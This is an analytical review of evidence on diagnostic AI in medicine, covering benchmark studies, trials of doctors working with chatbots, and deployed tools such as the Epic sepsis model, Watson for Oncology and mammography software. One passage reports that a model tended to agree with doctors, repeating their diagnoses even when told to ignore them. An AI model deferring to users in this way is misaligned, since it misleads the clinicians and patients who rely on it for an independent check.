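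- Doctors had typed in the symptoms, although the app was meant for patients, who may leave out or misdescribe what matters.
- With only seven doctors, one poor performer was enough to tip the comparison towards the AI.
- The researchers had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance.
- The three clinicians who judged the quality of the diagnoses often disagreed with one another.
- For a comparison with older symptom checkers, the researchers had used 30 of 45 available cases and had not chosen them blind.

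They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do much worse.

Babylon went public in New York in 2021, valued at about $4.2 billion. It ran out of money in 2023, and another company, eMed, bought its British business for about £500,000. Babylon had been losing a lot of money on its contracts to provide care, particularly in the United States, so its collapse is not evidence about the symptom checker. The exam claim had helped make the company famous, but Babylon never published a trial showing that patients who used the AI fared better.

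### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Babylon's vignettes were mostly ordinary, but Microsoft chose some of the hardest published cases, the Massachusetts General Hospital case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into a step-by-step exercise. A person or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request and invents a realistic result if the file has none. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct.

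Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks for errors. Microsoft compared it with the underlying models used alone and with 21 doctors from the United States and the UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience.

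| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), led with the 85.5% score and described it as more than four times the doctors' rate. It also described the system as both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. Both statements are true, but of different versions. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors, and the version that spent less than they did scored 79.9%. Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, and the panel mainly helped it reach similar accuracy with fewer or cheaper tests.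 News coverage kept the simpler message. For example, the headline of Mikhail's Fortune article, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025), also included "four times more accurately than doctors".

The doctors in Microsoft's study could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Microsoft explained that the journal's cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors normally look things up, and Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away textbooks and colleagues as well. They added that 21 doctors were too few and that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual.

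The number of doctors is the weakest of these complaints. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses, and the best of them got 41% right, so a larger group of generalists would probably not have come close to the AI. The ban on references mattered more. In October 2026 Microsoft published a peer-reviewed version in *Science* with a second group of results. Park (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), for the Korean site iNews24, that generalists scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches, against 83% for MAI-DxO. Allowing ordinary references closed about a quarter of the gap and reduced the AI's advantage from "almost four times as accurate" to a little over twice as accurate.

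The remaining gap is large and is good evidence that the system solves written puzzles of this kind better than a generalist working alone. It doesn't show how the system compares with specialists, because all the doctors in the 2025 study were primary care doctors or hospital generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. Carvalho and colleagues point to a pooled analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was right 52.1% of the time, about level with non-expert doctors and clearly behind experts. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's, so we can't infer much about current systems from the figure. But the same AI score can look good or bad depending on which doctors it is compared with.

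Every patient in the 304 cases was really ill, so the study also could not measure how often the system would find a disease in people with nothing serious, who make up most of a GP's patients. A system that always suspects something rare would score well on these cases but would often be wrong in a GP's surgery.

The *Science* version added cases drawn from hospital records, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe on the project's page, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries. On these cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%, according to Park. The doctors did much better on these less exotic patients than on the original cases, while the AI's score hardly changed. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reported that on emergency cases the panel added little to what the underlying model could do alone.

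Microsoft's grading was more reliable than one might expect, given that o3 both marked the answers and performed best. Microsoft's doctors re-marked 56 AI answers and 56 human ones and disagreed with o3 on five. In four of those, o3 had been too strict.

### Vignettes and emergency records at Harvard

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, ran a broader comparison in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested OpenAI's o1 models, mostly the preview version from September 2024, in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients.

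| Cases and measure | o1 or o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases: answers with full marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| 5 cases on what to do next: median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic vignettes: median score | 97% | 74% |
| 76 emergency patients on arrival: exact or very close diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| The same patients on admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

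The model included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 published hospital case conferences. Such cases might have been in its training data, so the researchers compared cases from before and after its training cut-off. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the model was no better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, and its lead on the six vignettes fell just short of statistical significance.

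The 89% against 34% result attracted the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a letter to *Science*, points out that the marking scheme for those five cases works like a checklist. An answer earns points for each listed item it includes and, in most questions, loses none for unnecessary or wrong ones. One question about weight loss had 22 items. A model that lists everything collects most of the points, unlike a doctor who orders only the three tests that matter. In the published cases, a plan of more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, was rated "helpful" for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

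The letter also noted that in five of the six experiments the doctors' scores came from earlier studies with different graders. In a trial that used the same five cases, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters, which supports the suspicion about length. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 55 points, but nobody knows how much of the gap comes from better judgement.

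The emergency experiment avoids most of these problems. Two senior doctors and o1 diagnosed the same 76 patients from the same unedited text at three points: on arrival, after the first doctor's examination, and on admission. Two other doctors marked the answers without being told whether a person or an AI had written them, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they could not tell. On arrival, o1 was right or very close for 51 patients, and the two doctors for 42 and 38. On admission, the counts were 62 for o1 and 60 and 53 for the doctors. The model's lead was largest on arrival, when there was least information, and its lead over the better doctor had almost disappeared by admission.

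The study's sample of 76 patients from one teaching hospital is small, and its sample of two doctors is very small. The two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. If the errors were concentrated among older patients or people who speak little English, for example, a good average score would hide the problem.

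The abstract of the 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* credited language models with superhuman reasoning. The version later published in *Science* toned down this claim, although the results had hardly changed. It dropped the word "superhuman", and its abstract said that models had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

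### Doctors working with a model

Hospitals are much more likely to give doctors a chatbot than to replace them with one, so several groups have tested doctors working with chatbots. In three randomised experiments, American doctors worked through short case descriptions in a one-hour session.

| Experiment | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors, diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
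| 92 doctors, treatment and other next steps (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| 70 doctors, diagnosis with a purpose-built chatbot (mean score) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 doctors who used ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, with 25 who used only the usual resources. Each doctor had up to six vignettes, based on real patients and never published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. GPT-4's score of 92% is therefore the share of these points it earned, though people often report it as the share of patients it diagnosed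 correctly.

Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 2 points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The score for GPT-4 alone is also less certain than it looks because it comes from three attempts at six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger experiment, which tested decisions about treatment and other next steps. Here GPT-4 did help, raising doctors' scores by 6.5 points after adjustment. Doctors using it also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, and correcting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. The marking scheme did not penalise wrong answers, so the researchers separately rated how harmful each answer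 could be. Severe potential harm was about equally common with the model (7.7%) and without it (7.5%).

The third experiment, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), was designed to fix what had gone wrong in the first. It reused the same six vignettes and marking scheme but had GPT-4 work with the doctor in a fixed sequence. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's opinion first, and others gave their own first. Both groups scored above the 75% that doctors scored without AI.

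This is encouraging, but the design is weaker than "randomised" suggests, because chance decided only whether doctors used the AI first or second. The 75% is the AI-second group's score before they saw the model's answers, so part of their gain to 82% may come from taking a second look. Comparing the AI-first group with that baseline is fairer, since they were different doctors. In the AI-second group, the scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Most of the overall benefit came from fewer very bad answers. Neither group did better than the model alone.

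### Members of the public using chatbots

The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well a person performs using it is much wider for people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name a condition that could explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine.

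When given the scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group, which was more likely to name a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that people often left out important symptoms in their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, usually among others, but many people did not pick it. The models' advice also varied with wording. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

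People acting out a scenario may try less hard than people who are really ill, and all three models are now old. But this is the only one of these experiments to test the people Babylon's app was meant for, and its results suggest that the objection to letting doctors type in the symptoms was serious.

### Why a strong model may add little

A model can help only if the person gives it the relevant facts, it gives an independent opinion, and the person recognises when that opinion is better than their own. The experiments showed failures at each of these steps.

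The doctors in the 2024 study got almost no training, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot once or never. They wrote their own questions, while the researchers gave the model the whole case in a carefully prepared prompt. Everett and colleagues used a purpose-built chatbot that required doctors to paste in the full case, which probably explains part of its better result.

Models also tend to agree with their users. When doctors in that study entered their own diagnoses along with the case, the model's list contained all three of them in 48% of the sampled cases, even though the researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answer. When the model answered first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in only 3%. Having the model answer first therefore makes it more useful as a check on the doctor, but doctors may then follow its mistakes.

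Judging the advice is the hardest part. Suppose a doctor gets 75 of 100 cases right alone and a model gets 90, as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 3 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 7 |

Suppose a doctor and a model are both right in 72 cases, only the model is right in 18, and only the doctor is right in 3. The model's advice can matter only in the 21 cases where exactly one of them is right. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad and sides with the model in half of these gets 72 + 9 + 1.5 = 82.5 cases right on average. Always following the model gives 90, and perfect judgement would give 93. So a doctor with a strong model can easily do worse than the model alone, and can beat it only by spotting its mistakes, which become rarer as models improve.

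AI therefore adds most when doctors score low on their own but can check its advice. Overlooked diagnoses often meet both conditions, because a doctor who had not thought of one can see at once that it fits. AI adds least when the doctor would have been right anyway, or when the doctor and the AI lack the same information.

All three experiments with doctors used GPT-4, and later models score much higher on some of the same material:

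| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences, full text: exact or very close diagnosis | GPT-4: 72.9% | o1-preview: 88.6% |
| Published case conferences, step by step | GPT-4o: 49.3% | o3: 78.6% |
| The six diagnostic vignettes | GPT-4: 92% | o1-preview: 97% |
| The five cases on what to do next | GPT-4: 42% | o1-preview: 89% |

The newer models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are stronger. Chatbots may still be able to help doctors despite the 2024 result. On the cases about next steps in particular, GPT-4 alone was barely better than the doctors, so it could add little, and a model that scores twice as high might help far more. But o1-preview got its results working by itself, and the experiments with people show that such a score can overstate the benefit in use by anywhere from a few points to sixty.

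### What a good result justifies

A clear win on test cases is a good reason to run a clinical trial, as Brodeur and colleagues concluded. The results can also help in designing the trial, for example by suggesting that AI is most useful when patients arrive in the emergency department, or that doctors should give the AI the patient's whole record.

A test on written cases cannot replace a trial, because a clinician has already done much of the doctor's work by the time a vignette exists. They have talked to the patient, examined them and decided which findings to write down. The emergency records were less tidy, but they too contained only what staff had chosen to record. Ordering an unnecessary biopsy in a vignette also harms nobody, and most of the marking schemes did not deduct a point for it. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*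 (2026), Peter Brodeur warned about his own study that a model may get the diagnosis right and still suggest tests that expose a patient to harm.

A trial should compare doctors who have the AI system with doctors who have only their usual resources. It should enroll patients as they arrive, including the many who turn out to have nothing serious, and measure correct diagnoses, missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the system's benchmark result did not establish any effect on patient outcomes.

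## Studies of diagnostic AI already in use

Hospitals often install diagnostic AI without waiting for a trial, and researchers then study how it performs on their patients. An external validation of an installed tool compares its results with what those patients turned out to have. This measures accuracy where the tool is used, but cannot show whether anyone's health improved. To find that out, researchers compare patients seen with the tool to patients seen before it arrived (a before-and-after study) or to patients seen without it over the same period (a side-by-side study).

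In both designs, the groups can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, compared stroke care at one British hospital before and after it began using an AI tool on 1 March 2020. They reported no other significant changes, but the COVID-19 pandemic hit British hospitals that month. Comparing hospitals over the same period avoids this problem, though the hospitals that adopt a tool first may also have keener staff or more money. If doctors choose which patients get the tool, they may choose the ones they already meant to treat. Researchers can correct only for differences they have recorded, such as age.

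### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment is associated with fewer deaths. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

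In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged nearly one in five of all patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 1,000 stays, the model would flag about 190 patients, 23 of them with sepsis, and miss another 47 with sepsis.

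Part of the gap arose because Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, a form of data leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
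|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants from an alert, a warning its staff do not already have, and there the model did slightly worse than chance. The test is somewhat harsh, because the model has less information early in a stay, and a doctor may order a blood culture without strongly suspecting sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so many of the model's correct alerts came too late to give them new information.

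Outside evaluations of this version produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where patients were sicker (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A study from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alert. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed that study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. An alert that makes many errors can still help if it prompts a quick check and staff have time to do it.

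Epic disputed the 2021 findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the company started work on a new version in February 2021, before the paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

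Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new one had sepsis, against 7% to 14% for the old. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a cut-off chosen at one hospital could work badly at another.

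Even these figures may overstate the new version's performance. It was sending alerts during the study, and some of those alerts may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Nobody measured whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

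### Retinal screening in Thailand

Epic's model had problems with the timing of its predictions, while Google's system for diabetic eye disease ran into problems in the clinics that used it. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. In its national screening programme, which began in 2013, trained staff grade photographs of patients' retinas.

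*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's system on stored photographs from that programme. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with 98%.

Google then put the system into clinics. Emma Beede and colleagues at the company observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of them for a 2020 paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The developers had built the system to reject poor photographs, since a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. It rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs that nurses took in the first six months. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made the pictures dim or blurred. After a rejection, the nurse had to refer the patient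 to a specialist, even when the nurse thought the photograph was readable. For some patients that meant a long journey and a day off work. The system also needed an internet connection to process each picture. When the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened about 100 people instead of the usual 200.

The 2019 comparison could not have revealed any of this, because it used stored photographs and measured only how well the system graded the pictures it accepted. The fieldwork showed how often the system accepted none.

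A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), tested the system's accuracy during live screening of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. Retina specialists who reviewed the same photographs had a sensitivity of 85% and the same specificity. The system's accuracy therefore carried over from stored pictures to live screening. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so it could not show whether the system helped more patients reach treatment in time or keep their sight.

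### Watson for Oncology

Researchers can check whether a patient developed sepsis or has a damaged retina. Advice on cancer treatment is harder to check, because nobody can see how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

After its Watson system won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop Watson for Oncology. The software read a patient's details and sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". IBM promoted it as a way to bring the knowledge of a leading cancer centre to patients anywhere, and hospitals in several countries, including China, South Korea, India and Thailand, tried it.

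Most of the published evidence is on how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own panel of cancer specialists. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies of Watson, with agreement ranging from 23% to 96%. In India, Watson agreed with the panel in 96% of lung cancers and 81% of colon cancers, and in one set of Thai cases it agreed in 94% of rectal cancers but only 56% of cervical cancers, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. Agreement was often loosely defined. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and counted Watson as agreeing when the panel's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories.

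High agreement is weak evidence of benefit. If Watson had given the panel's answer every time, it would have changed nobody's treatment. It could improve care only where the two disagreed, and the agreement rate does not show which answer was right in those cases. Low agreement does not prove that the advice was bad, either. One Chinese study attributed most disagreements to cost, and disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines. Because New York doctors had trained the system, the agreement rate partly measured how closely another hospital's practice resembled theirs. The better argument for Watson was that it might help hospitals with no specialist panel, but testing that would have meant comparing patients' results there with and without it.

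A separate Watson project, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, never reached routine use. A University of Texas System audit made public in early 2017 found that the hospital had spent $62 million on the project and then put it on hold. The auditors mostly criticised how MD Anderson had handled the contracts and payments, and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. One practical obstacle was that nobody had adapted the system to the hospital's new patient-record software.

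In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in STAT, a health news site, that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect advice from Watson for Oncology. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding heavily, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case and not a real patient, and the report described no harm to patients. According to the documents, doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. These findings make the agreement studies harder to interpret, because a system can match a panel on routine cases and still give dangerous advice on a few unusual ones.

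In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The announcement listed data and imaging products but not Watson for Oncology.

### Mammograms in Germany

The largest of these studies with a comparison group is PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 who had mammograms at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scan, as is usual in Germany, and 260,739 women had a scan read with AI support. The software marked scans it rated very probably normal. It also warned a radiologist who was about to clear a scan it rated highly suspicious.

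| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back for more tests, per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women than radiologists without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and did not call more women back.

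The radiologists chose whether to use the AI on each scan. The comparison would be unfair if the best radiologists used it most, or if radiologists used it more on certain kinds of scan. The researchers could correct for both problems because the software scored every scan in the background, including those read without it. They used the AI's score and the radiologist's identity to estimate how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group, a method called overlap weighting. The correction works only if the score and the radiologist's identity capture the important differences between the groups. For example, it would not account for a radiologist using the AI more when they had more time.

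Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. The number of extra cancers found is also only a surrogate endpoint. The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden gives stronger evidence on AI in screening.

An AI system that does well on stored scans may still need adjusting for live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammogram system on 115,973 stored British scans. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, with nearly the same specificity. The researchers also ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, and had to reset its cut-off because the new data differed from the old.

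### Stroke scans in England

Many strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Removing the clot, a procedure called thrombectomy, can prevent lasting disability, but nearly three quarters of English stroke patients first go to their nearest hospital, which usually cannot do it. Doctors there have to spot the blocked artery and quickly send the patient to a hospital that can. A program called Brainomix 360 Stroke highlights signs of a clot or brain damage on the scan and lets both hospitals see the images at once.

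*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by much of the same team as the 2024 one. It combined a before-and-after comparison with a side-by-side one, using the national stroke register to compare 26 hospitals that received the program with the other 81 that admit stroke patients.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
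|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy, 26 hospitals with the program | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Thrombectomy, 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Clot-dissolving drugs, 26 hospitals | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Clot-dissolving drugs, 81 other hospitals | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere during these years. If the 26 hospitals had matched the others' 62.5% growth, their thrombectomy rate would have reached about 3.7%. On this comparison, the program accounts for at most about 0.9 points of the 2.3-point increase, or roughly 140 of some 16,000 patients. The true effect could be larger, because 69% of the other hospitals had also adopted AI software by the end, or smaller, because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random and may have been improving faster anyway.

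The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Of those whose scans the program had processed, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, against 3.4% of the rest. Among transferred patients, the typical time before leaving the first hospital was 128 minutes with the program and 192 without. The main worry is that staff used the program mostly when they already suspected a large clot. The figures for clot-dissolving drugs support that worry. Patients whose scans the program had processed were about twice as likely to get these drugs (17.7% against 9.0%), yet the share of all patients getting them at these hospitals fell after the program arrived. If the program had doubled their use, that share should have risen. After the researchers corrected for age, severity and other recorded differences, patients whose scans the program had processed still had 57% higher odds of thrombectomy, but an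 alternative correction reduced this to 29%.

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) announced that around 15,000 patients had directly benefited and that treatment came more than an hour earlier. The first figure matches the 15,377 patients whose scans the program processed, of whom 912 had a thrombectomy. The hour is the difference in departure times, measured in 747 patients. At discharge, 47.1% of patients in the AI group had little or no disability, compared with 45.6% of the others, and 10.5% of each group had died. Data on disability after six months were missing for more than three quarters of patients. Four of the researchers worked for Brainomix, but a separate organisation did the analysis.

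Still, the study has one advantage over PRAIM. Randomised trials have already shown that thrombectomy helps suitable patients, so if the program did lead to more thrombectomies, the additional patients treated very probably benefited.

### Colonoscopists without their AI

Doctors who get used to AI may also work differently when it is off. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI tools draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months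 after, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

Several experts doubted that this showed a loss of skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also asked whether people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

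Over the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Since AI usually raises detection, something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered it on days with and without AI. But the difference could be due to chance, or doctors who had come to rely on the boxes might look less carefully even when the boxes are there. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion matters for randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, because those trials will exaggerate AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

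The drop also appeared in only some measures. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was the same in both periods, at about six per 100 colonoscopies.

A Norwegian study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

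| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and nobody became clearly worse after they stopped using it. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Norwegian doctors had given up AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear on the screen but could still find polyps without it.

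In a 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They want randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI, timed carefully enough to separate its effect from other changes in a clinic over a few months.

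## Randomised trials of AI in cancer screening

Cancer screening has produced the largest randomised trials of diagnostic AI. Randomisation prevents radiologists from biasing the comparison by choosing when to use the AI, as they could in PRAIM, the German mammogram study. But most of these trials count the cancers or polyps that doctors find, and finding more of them does not necessarily reduce deaths.

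### Why finding more cancers may not save lives

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which breast cancer deaths fell by 20% to 40% among women invited to mammography. The value of adding AI depends on whether the extra cancers it helps to find are dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found too late.

Some cancers found at screening may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy and gain nothing. Nobody can tell which patients these are, so researchers estimate the share from whole populations. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate of 3.7% of the cancers found at screening. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance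 in breast screening* gives estimates from about 10% to over 50%.

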